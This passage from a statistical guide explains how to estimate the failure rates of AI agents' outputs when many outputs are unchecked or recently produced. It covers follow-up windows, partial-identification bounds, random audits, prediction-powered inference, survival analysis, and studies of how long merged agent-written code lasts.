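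The analyst then chooses a data cut and saves a copy of the log as it stood on that date. Failures that come to light later belong in the next version. On 31 July 2026, for instance, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had no known break-in, and on 30 September it had one. Both counts are correct for their dates, but mixing them in a comparison would be misleading. If complaints are added to the log only once a month, the analyst should wait for the next batch before copying the log, and include only failures detected on or before the date of the data cut.

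### Tabulating failures by month and age

The analyst can turn this log into a table with a row for each production month and a column for each age. Suppose the new generation in the running example produced its outputs in three batches, on 2 August, 1 September and 1 October. At the data cutoff of 31 October, the batches are 90, 60 and 30 days old.

| Production month | Outputs | Failures known by day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 |
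|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 2,000 | 16 | 24 | 30 |
| September | 3,000 | 24 | 36 | Too early |
| October | 5,000 | 40 | Too early | Too early |

The last figure in each row is the number of failures known at the data cut, and these figures add up to the 106 failures in the simple rate. Each column compares batches at the same age. By day 30, each batch has a known failure rate of 0.8%, so the table shows no sign that the agent is getting better or worse. Entering zeros in the cells marked "Too early" would be a mistake, because nobody yet knows how many failures belong there.

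In real data, an agent produces outputs throughout the month, so those from 1 October would be 30 days old at the cut and those from 30 October only one day old. The analyst should calculate each output's age from the date it was produced, and fill in a month's cell for a given age only when all of that month's outputs have reached that age. Weekly rows make the table more current but leave fewer failures in each cell.

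### Choosing a follow-up window

A fixed follow-up window gives every output the same amount of time to fail. For a 60-day window, the analyst takes all outputs that are at least 60 days old and counts only the failures detected in each output's first 60 days. In the example, all 10,000 outputs are at least 30 days old, and 80 of their 106 known failures were detected within 30 days, so the 30-day rate is 0.8%. Including the 26 failures detected later would wrongly give the simple rate of 1.06% again.

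| Window | Outputs old enough | Failures within the window | Rate | Latest batch included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 1 October |
| 60 days | 5,000 | 60 | 1.2% | 1 September |
| 90 days | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 2 August |
| 180 days | 0 | – | Not yet available | None |

A longer window includes more of the eventual failures but fewer of the recent outputs. The 30-day rate covers all three batches and misses 60% of the failures that will eventually come to light. The 90-day rate misses only a quarter, but it leaves out the agent's work in September and October and is less precise. The standard error of a small failure rate is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of failures, which is about 11% of the rate for 80 failures and 18% for 30.

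A 180-day window would capture every failure in the example, but the result may come too late to guide a decision. If the developer replaces its model every 90 days, a model's last outputs turn 180 days old 270 days after its release. By then the developer has released two newer models and is about to release a third.

The choice of window should depend on how quickly the relevant failures surface. A crash may come to light within days, whereas a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone looks for it or exploits it, so using different windows for different kinds of failure often makes sense. The team can use an older model's delay curve to estimate what share of failures each window will miss. It should choose the window before it sees the new results, because a developer who could choose between reporting 0.8% and 1.5% would have an incentive to report the lower rate. The team can also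 report results for both a short and a long window, with the number of outputs behind each.

A window also has to be long enough to include the team's reviews. If staff read transcripts once a quarter, a 30-day rate will miss most of the failures that they can find only by reading. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip would have counted in a 90-day window but not in a 60-day one. Even a 180-day window would have missed the January break-in, because at least 182 days passed before Anthropic found it. For failures like these, the rate means little unless the team also reports what share of the outputs someone has checked.

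## Bounding the rate when many outputs have not been checked

Suppose an agent has produced 10,000 outputs. Staff have checked 6,000 of them and found 90 failures, and nobody has checked the other 4,000. For simplicity, assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that an output that passes a check never fails later.

Of the 6,000 checked outputs, 90 failed, a rate of 1.5%. The rate for all 10,000 outputs is the same only if the unchecked ones fail equally often.

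### Worst-case bounds

The team can start by assuming nothing about the 4,000 unchecked outputs. If none of them failed, the overall rate is 90 out of 10,000, or 0.9%. If all of them failed, it is 4,090 out of 10,000, or 40.9%. Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. Francesca Molinari's survey, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), credits Charles Manski with pioneering it in 1989.

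The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (checked share × rate among checked) + (unchecked share × rate among unchecked)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 1.5% plus 0.4 times an unknown rate. The unknown rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the bounds are 40 percentage points apart, which equals the unchecked share. Similarly, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that for ratings from 1 to M, the bounds on the average are M − 1 times the missing share apart. If the team rated the severity of each output's problems from 1 to 5, the bounds on the average severity would be 1.6 points apart.

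A larger sample doesn't narrow the bounds if the share checked stays the same. With 100,000 outputs, 60,000 of them checked and 900 failures, the bounds are still 0.9% and 40.9%. More data reduces only sampling error, which is already about 0.1 percentage points for the floor with 10,000 outputs. Molinari's survey stresses that the problem of missing outcomes remains unless someone collects different and better data, for instance with fewer outcomes missing. Checking more of the backlog does narrow the bounds, but slowly. With 10,000 outputs, each additional 100 checked brings them one percentage point closer together.

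Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to tests of language models. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates the range of results that majority voting among a model's answers could have given when the logs record whether each answer was correct but not what it was.

### Adding one assumption at a time

To get narrower bounds from the same data, the team has to assume something about the unchecked outputs.

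| Unchecked outputs fail... | Floor | Ceiling | What would make this false |
|---|---|---|---|
| at any rate | 0.9% | 40.9% | Nothing |
| at most three times as often as checked ones | 0.9% | 2.7% | Reviewers skipped a kind of task that the agent does very badly |
| at most as often as checked ones | 0.9% | 1.5% | Reviewers started with the easy cases |
| at least half as often, and at most as often | 1.2% | 1.5% | Reviewers started with the easy cases, or complaints had already led them to nearly all the failures |
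| exactly as often as checked ones | 1.5% | 1.5% | Any link between failing and being checked |

The second row caps the unchecked outputs' failure rate at 4.5%, so the ceiling is 0.9% plus 0.4 × 4.5%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a similar cap for election polls, which limits how far nonrespondents can differ from respondents. They also restate Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. The last row gives a single number only because it rests on the strongest assumption. Dominitz and Manski think researchers often make this kind of assumption out of convention, whether or not it is correct.

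It can be easier to ask how many failures the backlog would have to contain to change a decision. Suppose the organisation tolerates a failure rate of up to 2%, or 200 failures. The agent exceeds this only if the backlog contains more than 110 failures, a rate of 2.75%, which is about 1.8 times the rate among checked outputs. People who know what kind of work is in the backlog can probably judge whether that is plausible.

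### Why reviewers checked some outputs first

The reason for each review usually shows which of these assumptions is safe. If staff start with outputs that users complained about, the checked outputs should fail more often than the rest, and 1.5% is a reasonable ceiling. That ceiling may not hold when users can't see the failure, as with a data leak, or when no user looks at the output.

If staff check easy cases first, such as short logs from simple tasks, 1.5% is more likely to be a lower bound. The upper bound then stays at 40.9% unless we assume a limit, such as that unchecked outputs fail at most three times as often as checked ones.

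Checking the riskiest cases first makes 1.5% a ceiling again, if the reviewers judge the risk correctly. Anthropic's July 2026 review, for instance, missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The 1.5% can also become a floor if people avoid being checked. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, gives the example of a disease for which testing carries a stigma. A team that gets blamed for failures might likewise put off reviewing its worst logs.

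Splitting the outputs into groups, called strata, helps when reviewers treat some kinds of work differently from others. Suppose the 10,000 outputs come from routine and risky tasks.

| Task | Outputs | Checked | Failures found | Unchecked | Failures in backlog at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 5,000 | 40 (0.8%) | 2,000 | 16 |
| Risky | 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 2,000 | 100 |
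| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 90 (1.5%) | 4,000 | 116 |

If unchecked outputs fail at most as often as checked ones of the same kind, there are at most 206 failures, and the failure rate is at most about 2.1%. Treating all outputs alike gives a smaller upper bound of 1.5%. The bounds differ because staff had checked 71% of the routine outputs but only 33% of the risky ones, so risky outputs are a larger share of the unchecked group. Unchecked outputs could fail no more often than checked ones within each kind of task and still fail more often overall.

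Without any assumptions, splitting the outputs into risky and routine tasks leaves the overall bounds at 0.9% and 40.9%. The split does show that the rate is more uncertain for risky tasks, where it could be anywhere from 1.7% to 68.3%, than for routine tasks, where it could be from 0.6% to 29.1%.

An analyst who assumes that checked and unchecked outputs fail at the same rate within each kind of task gets a single estimate of 2.1%. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this requires that whether a case is checked be unrelated to its outcome among cases with the same recorded characteristics, and that every kind of case have some chance of being checked. The first condition may fail when the people choosing cases use "soft information" that nobody recorded. For example, a reviewer might open a log because the agent's closing message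 sounded odd, which the table does not record.

### Bounds on the COVID-19 infection rate

In April 2020, health authorities knew the infection status only of people who had been tested. By 6 April, they had tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, treated everyone else's status as missing data. With no assumptions about untested people, the upper and lower bounds on the share of people infected were more than 98 percentage points apart in all three places.

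Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were infected at most as often as tested ones. This was credible because people usually needed symptoms or close contact with a known case to get a test. The swab tests missed some infections, so they assumed that between 10% and 40% of the negative results were wrong. In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. If 40% of the other 80.5% were wrong, 51.7% of tested people were infected, which gave an upper bound for the whole state.

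Stoye pointed out that the ceiling depended heavily on the assumption about wrong negatives. If 40% of negative results may be wrong, the ceiling can't fall below 40% even when every test is negative. Stoye assumed instead that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections among the people tested. The ceiling for Illinois is then 19.5% divided by 0.7, or 27.9%.

| Place, 6 April 2020 | Tested | Positive tests | Bounds of Manski and Molinari | Ceiling of Stoye |
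|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 27.9% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 58.3% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 26.3% |

The ceiling drops further if testing was strongly targeted at infected people. If their odds of getting a test were at least twice as high as other people's, Stoye's ceiling for Illinois is 16.2%, and if they were at least five times as high, it is 8.9%. An analyst could similarly lower the ceiling on an agent's failure rate by assuming that the odds of being checked were at least twice as high for failed outputs as for others, which is plausible when complaints lead to reviews.

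Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, obtained much narrower ranges by modelling who got tested. They looked at how the share of positive tests changed from day to day as states tested more or fewer people, and extrapolated to what the share would be if everyone were tested. For 7 April they estimated that 2.6% of people in Illinois were infected (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 5.3%) and 7.5% in New York (3.3% to 17.1%). They caution that the intervals would be wider if they allowed for doubt about the model.

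A survey in April 2020 offers a rough check. *Utility of Newborn Dried Blood Spots to Ascertain Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* reports that the survey found 14.0% of people in New York State had been infected. That is well inside Manski and Molinari's bounds. It is nearly twice the central estimate of Benatia and colleagues, but still within their interval. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since antibodies also reveal past infections. The survey also wasn't a strictly random sample. According to *High-Throughput Multiplex SARS-CoV-2 IgG Microsphere Immunoassay for Dried Blood Spots*, staff collected blood samples at places like grocery stores, so they probably missed many people who were staying at home.

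Indiana tested a random sample of people between 25 and 29 April, as Menachemi, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2020) report in *Population Point Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Based on a Statewide Random Sample*. The corrected estimate, published in an *Erratum* (2020), was that 2.79% of people had a current or previous infection, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.02% to 3.70%. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports that the bounds from non-random testing in neighbouring Illinois were still 0.4% to 52.5% on 24 April.

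Even the Indiana figure depends on an assumption about the people missing from the sample. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) reports that the researchers contacted 15,495 people and ended up with a sample of 3,658, or 24%. Without any assumption about the other 76%, the range would widen to roughly 0.7% to 77%.

### Auditing a random part of the backlog

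A random audit of an agent's outputs is easier than a health survey, where some of the people selected decline to take part. Suppose the team randomly picks 400 of the 4,000 unchecked outputs, and reviewers find 8 failures, or 2%. The best estimate is then 80 failures in the backlog. Adding the 90 known failures gives 170, for an overall rate of 1.7%.

The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.87% to 3.90% for the backlog's failure rate. Multiplying both ends by 0.4 and adding 0.9% gives 1.25% to 2.46% for all 10,000 outputs. The audit narrows the range from 40 percentage points to about 1.2. If staff had picked the 400 outputs themselves and found the same 8 failures, the worst-case bounds would still be 0.98% and 36.98%.

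The audit must account for every output on the random list. If 20 of the 400 logs are unreadable, the team shouldn't replace them with readable ones, because whatever damaged the logs may also have made the agent fail. If the other 380 logs contain 8 failures, the full audit has between 8 and 28, depending on how many of the 20 failed. That gives a failure rate of 2% to 7%, before allowing for sampling error.

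A more precise estimate requires a larger audit. In each of the table's hypothetical audits, reviewers find failures in 2% of the outputs they check.

| Outputs audited | Failures found | 95% interval for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.00% to 3.72% |
| 400 | 8 | 1.25% to 2.46% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.39% to 2.13% |

The last interval is slightly too wide because the calculation does not account for the 1,000 reviewed outputs being a quarter of the backlog. The first 400 reviews narrow the interval far more than the next 600.

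Small audits are noisy in practice too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that three human trainers scored 2,611 recordings of AI agents in production between March and August 2026, mostly in batches of 68 to 335. The share of recordings with a critical failure ranged from zero to 11.1% across batches. The standard errors were one to two percentage points, so a team that acted on a single batch would sometimes be responding to chance.

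Finding out whether any failures exist takes fewer reviews than estimating their rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether humans understand AI-generated research. It calculates that if 25% of the audited work fails, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 2% fails, the same chance requires 228 audits. Auditors could choose most cases by importance or signs of risk, but the paper recommends picking some at random or by stratified sampling so that trends are meaningful.

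### Checking risky outputs more often

A team may want to focus more of its audit on risky work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends oversampling categories that are rare but critical, such as conversations about mental health crises. The team can still estimate the overall failure rate if it picks outputs at random within each category and weights the results by each category's share of all outputs.

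Suppose the team audits 100 of the 2,000 routine outputs in the backlog and finds 1 failure, then audits 300 of the 2,000 risky ones and finds 9. Each audited routine output represents 20 in the backlog, and each audited risky one represents about 6.7. The weighted estimate is 20 failures among the routine outputs and 60 among the risky ones, or 80 in total, which again gives an overall rate of 1.7%. Without the weights, 10 failures in 400 audited outputs would give an estimate of 100 failures in the backlog and an overall rate of 1.9%.

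Oversampling risky outputs gives reviewers more failures to study, but it may not make the estimated rate more precise. When failures are rare, the estimate is most precise if each group's share of the reviews is roughly proportional to its size times the square root of its failure rate. If risky outputs fail three times as often, they should get about 1.7 times as many reviews per output, or about 250 of the 400. The split of 300 and 100 is slightly less precise than an equal one, because a single failure among the few routine outputs reviewed changes the estimate so much.

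The problem is greater when an automatic scanner sorts the outputs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimated the share of true violations that a scanner caught. Violations were rare, so the researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark instead of taking a simple random sample. They still had trouble reaching 100 verified violations, and their confidence intervals were wide.

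### Adding an automatic grader

A language model can grade the whole backlog cheaply, but its verdicts may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* combines its verdicts on all outputs with human labels on a random part of them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. In its basic form:

estimate = grader's rate in the whole backlog + (human rate in the audit − grader's rate in the audit)

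The term in brackets corrects the grader's bias. A grader that flags too many outputs should do so in both the audit and the backlog, so the excess cancels out on average. The correction works even with a poor grader, as long as the audit is random and nobody used the audited outputs to adjust the grader.

Suppose the grader flags 160 of the 4,000 outputs (4%), including 20 of the 400 in the audit (5%). Human reviewers found 8 failures in the audit (2%), of which the grader had flagged 7. The basic estimate of the backlog's failure rate is 4% + (2% − 5%), or 1%. This estimate is unbiased, but its standard error here is about a third larger than that of the human audit alone, because the grader's 13 false alarms in the audit add noise.

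A later version called PPI++ deals with this by adjusting the weight given to the grader's verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate can be calculated by hand. In the audit, 7 of the 20 flagged outputs and 1 of the 380 unflagged ones had failed. Applying these rates to the 160 flagged and 3,840 unflagged outputs in the backlog gives 56 and 10 failures, or about 1.65%. The overall rate is then 1.56%. This is lower than the audit's 1.7% because the audit happened to include more than its share of flagged outputs. The standard error is about 16% smaller than for the human audit alone, as if reviewers had read about 565 outputs instead of 400.

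This usefully reduces the amount of human review needed but doesn't replace it. The estimate also depends heavily on one unflagged failure, which accounts for 10 of the 66, and it requires the human labels to be correct. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports that people miss a larger share of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare.

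Researchers have applied the method to rankings (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026) and to comparing automatic metrics (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* warns that most versions assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team breaks this assumption if it finds a failure and then audits more outputs like it. The team can keep those extra reviews separate from the random audit, or use one of the newer versions designed for such cases.

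### Are the bounds too wide to act on?

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, calculated best and worst cases for several measures of a classifier's performance when 10%, 20% or 30% of the correct labels were missing. They concluded that the bounds were "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner". They prefer multiple imputation, which fills in each missing label at random according to an estimated probability, repeats this many times, and reports the spread of the results. In their experiments, the results generally fell around the true value, even when a label's value affected whether it was missing.

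The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. Dervovic and Cashmore normally take them from a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For someone who wants to assume less, they suggest using one half for each missing label, or the average from the training data. In the backlog example, one half gives an overall failure rate of 20.9%, with a 95% range of 20.3% to 21.5%, while the 1.5% rate seen among checked outputs gives a range of 1.35% to 1.65%. Both ranges look precise but they are far apart, an example of what Manski calls "incredible certitude". They show only the chance variation in filling in the labels, not the uncertainty about the probability.

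Wide bounds can also be enough for some decisions. An organisation that tolerates a failure rate of at most 0.5% can reject the agent straight away, because the agent's failure rate is at least 0.9%. Similarly, Stoye's bounds put the death rate among people infected with COVID-19 in Italy above 0.1% from 29 March 2020, and at 0.26% or more by 24 April, which Stoye considers well above the rate for flu. These bounds counted against some people's speculation early in the pandemic that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu.

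When the bounds are too wide to show whether using an agent is worthwhile, someone still has to decide. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose each output saves a company $4 and each failure costs it $100, so that the agent pays for itself if it fails less than 4% of the time. If the true rate is 0.9%, refusing to use the agent forgoes $3.10 per output. If it is 40.9%, using the agent loses $36.90 per output. Under this rule, the company would give the agent about 8% of the work, which keeps regret to at most about $2.86 per output in either case.

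Manski recommends a similar approach for public policy, in which a government assigns people or places to different policies at random and adjusts the share under each policy as evidence comes in. The company could do the same with its agent, but in this example it would do better to audit 400 outputs first. The upper end of the resulting interval is 2.46%, well below the break-even rate of 4%, so the company can use the agent for all future work if that work resembles the past.

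## Using follow-up time: survival curves for agent outputs

A fixed window discards the information from outputs with shorter follow-up. In the running example, the 90-day rate uses only the 2,000 outputs from August, although the team also followed the other 8,000 for 30 or 60 days. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, the most common tool of survival analysis, uses every output for as long as it was followed.

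### The Kaplan-Meier estimator by hand

The analyst first splits the outputs' ages into intervals. An output is *at risk* in an interval if, when the interval starts, it is still under observation and has no known failure. For each interval, the analyst calculates the share of at-risk outputs that fail before the interval ends.

In the first 30 days, all 10,000 outputs of the new generation are at risk and 80 fail. The October batch then leaves the calculation because it is only 30 days old at the data cut. The August and September batches had 5,000 outputs, of which 40 have already failed, so 4,960 are at risk in the second interval, and 20 of them fail. Only the August batch is followed past day 60. By then, 24 of its 2,000 outputs have failed, and 6 of the remaining 1,976 fail by day 90.

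| Age in days | At risk | Failures | Share that gets through the interval | Share without a failure so far | Share failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 10,000 | 80 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 30 to 60 | 4,960 | 20 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 60 to 90 | 1,976 | 6 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.5% |

An output reaches day 90 without a failure only if it gets through all three intervals, so the analyst multiplies the three shares. The product is 98.5%, which means 1.5% have failed by day 90. The older generation had also reached 1.5% at that age (75% of 2%).

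The 90-day window also gave 1.5%, but with a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The Kaplan-Meier estimate's effective sample size is about 4,800, the number of outputs a 90-day window would need for the same precision.

Outputs in a real log have many different ages, and statistical software repeats the calculation at each age where a failure occurs. The method works only if failures become known without a special check, so the analyst should handle unread transcripts with the bounds and audits used for the backlog.

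### Where the curve stops

The new generation's curve ends at day 90, the age of its oldest outputs. A quarter of the older generation's failures were discovered after day 90, but we cannot tell from the new generation's data whether a similar share of its failures will be discovered that late.

The end of a survival curve can also mislead, because few outputs are that old. *Will It Survive?*, by Rahman and colleagues, plots separate curves for code from Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer, and for code from four "supervised assistants" (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The assistants' curve drops suddenly at day 223 and Devin's at day 313, each because of a single pull request.

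A *cure model* is used to estimate the share of outputs that will never fail. It assumes that a share p will eventually fail and the rest never will. Of the outputs that eventually fail, a fraction F(t) have failed by age t, so the share of all outputs that have failed by then is p × F(t). Software finds the p and F that best fit the data. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse.

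However, very different values of p can fit the same data equally well. With exponential delays, a cure model that matches the running example at days 30 and 90 gives an eventual failure rate of about 1.8%. The Weibull distribution, another common choice, lets discovery slow down as outputs age. With Weibull delays, even a model in which every output eventually fails gives 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.5% at the three ages, although only about 12% of the outputs would have failed after ten years. The true rate in the example is 2%, but data from the first 90 days can't show which value of p is right.

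Cure models are more credible when the curve has been flat for a long time and many outputs are still at risk. Tests of sufficient follow-up check for this, typically by comparing the age at the latest failure with the longest follow-up. The new generation would do badly on such a test because six outputs failed in the last 30 days of the curve. Even passing would not prove much, because the test cannot rule out failures that only start to surface after the follow-up ends, such as those from dormant defects.

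### When follow-up time is related to risk

The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that, at any given age, outputs with short follow-up fail at the same rate as outputs with long follow-up. In the example, it uses the August outputs to estimate how often the October outputs will fail after day 30. This is reasonable if the agent does the same kind of work for the same kind of user throughout.

Suppose again that the 5,000 October outputs came from harder tasks and will eventually fail at 3%, and the others at 1%. As before, 1.5% of all outputs will fail within 90 days, and 80 fail in the first 30. But the October outputs then leave the calculation, and only 10 and 3 outputs fail in the next two intervals. The estimate for day 90 is 1.15%, which is too low. If the hard tasks came first and the easy ones last, the estimate would be 1.85%.

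Early users of a new model often differ from later ones. A developer may release it first to a few experienced customers, or enthusiasts may give it their hardest problems first. Follow-up can also end because of failures. If dissatisfied customers cancel and stop reporting problems, the remaining customers' reports will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Drawing a separate curve for each batch can reveal the problem. With harder tasks in October, 1.2% of that month's outputs would have failed by day 30, compared with 0.4% of earlier outputs. A gap between the Kaplan-Meier estimate and the fixed-window rate is another warning sign. The 90-day window would give 0.75% here because it uses only the easy August tasks.

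A gap of this kind appears in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), a study of real code that looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem in an earlier one. Among pull requests followed for a full 30 days, 3.68% of those by agents and 2.34% of those by humans needed a fix within that time. The study's Kaplan-Meier curves, which also include more recent pull requests, reach 4.5% and 2.6% by day 30.

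Some of the difference may be chance, but the mix of agents was also changing. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, and the data for this comparison end on 28 June, so many of the Codex pull requests were probably too recent for the 30-day window. Codex also had the highest fix rate of the five agents in the study's full data, at 5.5% compared with 3.7% for Devin. Both 3.68% and 4.5% depend on which agents people were using at the time, so neither is a general fix rate for "AI agents".

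### Outputs that disappear before they fail

Developers may delete or replace agent-written code before a bug in it appears. Statisticians call this a *competing event* because it prevents the failure from occurring.

Suppose a team follows 1,000 code changes for 60 days. In the first 30 days, 10 of them fail. On day 30 the developers replace another 400 that have shown no problem, and 6 of the remaining 590 fail in the next 30 days. If an analyst treats the replaced changes as censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the failure rate is 2.0%. But 16 of the 1,000 changes failed, which gives a *cumulative incidence* of 1.6%. Cumulative incidence is the share of all outputs that have failed by a given age when some have been removed for other reasons.

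The cumulative incidence is the better guide to how many failures users will encounter. The 2.0% figure is an estimate of the share of changes that would have failed if developers had replaced none of them. It is accurate only if the replaced changes would have failed as often as the others, which is doubtful if developers replaced code because it looked fragile.

A low cumulative incidence of failure can also be a sign of poor work. If developers replace most of an agent's work within a week, few of its bugs will have time to surface. The analyst should report the share of outputs replaced next to the share that failed.

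### Comparing groups with a hazard ratio

The *hazard* is the rate at which outputs still at risk fail at a given age. Between days 30 and 60, 20 of the new generation's 4,960 outputs at risk failed, as did 40 of the older generation's 9,920, so the hazard was 0.40% for both. The *hazard ratio*, one hazard divided by the other, is therefore 1. It is also 1 in the other two intervals, but the ratio of the two simple rates was 0.53.

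A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, at any given age, outputs in the first group fail at a rate 50% higher than those in the second. Researchers usually estimate hazard ratios with a Cox model, which can also adjust for differences such as the size of a code change. A *stratified* Cox model compares outputs only with others that share some characteristic, such as coming from the same software project.

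A single hazard ratio is easiest to interpret when the ratio is the same at every output age. Otherwise, the single figure is an average that depends on how long the study lasted. An agent whose bugs surface quickly could have a ratio of 2 in the first month and 0.5 afterwards, and a short study would make it look worse than a long one would.

The hazard ratio has two versions when there are competing events. A Cox model that treats replaced outputs as censored compares failure rates among the outputs still in place. A *Fine-Gray model* compares cumulative incidence instead, so an agent whose work people quickly discard gets a lower ratio.

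### How long merged agent code lasts

Most public evidence on how agents' work fares over time comes from open-source code, where anyone can trace a line from its merge to its next change. This research began partly as a response to GitClear, a code-analysis company. Rahman and colleagues say GitClear reported that the share of lines rewritten or reverted within two weeks had risen as AI assistants spread, and they call the resulting worry the "disposable code hypothesis".

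Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the human lines. Yet the hazard ratio for any change or deletion was 1.11, which would mean agents' lines changed slightly sooner, though the 95% confidence interval (0.85 to 1.45) is compatible with a difference in either direction.

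Censoring probably contributed to the higher raw survival of the agents' lines, which were younger on average and had less time to change. The raw shares and the hazard ratio also make different comparisons, since the shares pool all repositories while the hazard ratio compares lines within the same repository and adjusts for file type.

The mix of projects can create a gap between agents and humans even when authorship has no effect. Suppose developers change 10% of all lines in a quiet project and 50% in a busy one, whoever wrote them. If agents add 80% of their lines to the quiet project and humans split theirs equally, developers will change 18% of the agents' lines and 30% of the humans' lines. Large commits can also dominate the raw shares of changed lines. It is unclear how much project mix and large commits each contributed to the real gap.

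Xia and Miller also checked whether the agents' later start had distorted their results. They repeated the analysis for August 2025 to May 2026, when both groups contributed a lot of code, and compared survival at 90, 180 and 270 days after the merge. The gaps between agents and humans were about the same as in the full data.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that agents' lines of code lasted longer than human lines in the same repository. With pull requests weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The advantage came from the supervised assistants, whose ratio was 0.76, and mainly from Copilot and Codex. Devin's ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference. With lines weighted equally instead, the overall ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

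The ratio also changed as the code aged. It was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from day 14 to day 90, and 0.65 after that, so a two-week study of the same code would have found no difference between agents and humans. Over the first 90 days, agents' lines stayed unchanged for an average of only 0.8 days longer than human lines, a difference well within the margin of error.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found less favourable results for agents. They sampled 1,560 commits from humans and from each of five agents, all from merged pull requests, and rechecked the code after three days, one week and three weeks. At each point, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have all their added lines intact. Agents' commits also had more *churn*, meaning developers reworked a larger share of the code. The differences were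 statistically significant but small.

Part of this difference may come from the size of the changes. A commit counts as intact only if every added line is unchanged, so larger commits are less likely to stay intact. The median sizes in the study were 60 lines for human pull requests and 376 for Claude Code's. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, about 55% of 60-line commits would stay intact but only 2% of 376-line ones. Size does not explain the result for Codex, though, because its pull requests were slightly smaller than the human ones.

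### When a change means a failure

Developers also change code that works, so a change doesn't always indicate a failure. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues in which developers modified AI-generated files most often to extend features and human-written files most often to fix bugs. Studies that count fixes are therefore more useful for estimating a failure rate than studies that count all changes.

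Xia and Miller sorted the later changes by purpose, first with rules based on file types and commit message wording, then with a language model for unclear cases. Agents' lines underwent corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at a 49% higher rate than human lines (hazard ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). A Fine-Gray model, which accounts for lines that disappeared for other reasons, gave almost the same ratio, 1.46.

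By 180 days after the merge, the cumulative incidence of bug-fix changes was 4.0% for the agents' lines and 2.7% for the human ones. By the end of the study, developers had changed about a quarter of the agents' lines and a third of the human ones for any reason. Counting every change as a failure would have overstated failure rates several times over and made humans look worse than agents.

Even these figures only approximate defect rates, because a programmer who fixes a bug may also change sound lines nearby. Semgrep, a program that scans code for security weaknesses, also flagged agents' commits more often per line than human ones, 1.14 times as often overall and 1.51 times as often for serious weaknesses. Follow-up time cannot explain this difference, because Xia and Miller scanned the code as it stood right after each commit.

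Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fixes that are closer to confirmed failures. A later pull request was a candidate fix if it was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days. Two of the researchers and a language model then judged whether it repaired the original change. Among agents' pull requests with full follow-up in the complete data, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. An automatic rule based on shared files would have given a failure rate about five times as high.

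Within the same repositories, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix compared with humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The study describes its rates as lower bounds because its method misses fixes that took longer than 30 days or changed other files. Half of the fixes it found within 30 days came in the first week, but the share of all failures that surface that early may be lower, since later fixes were not counted.

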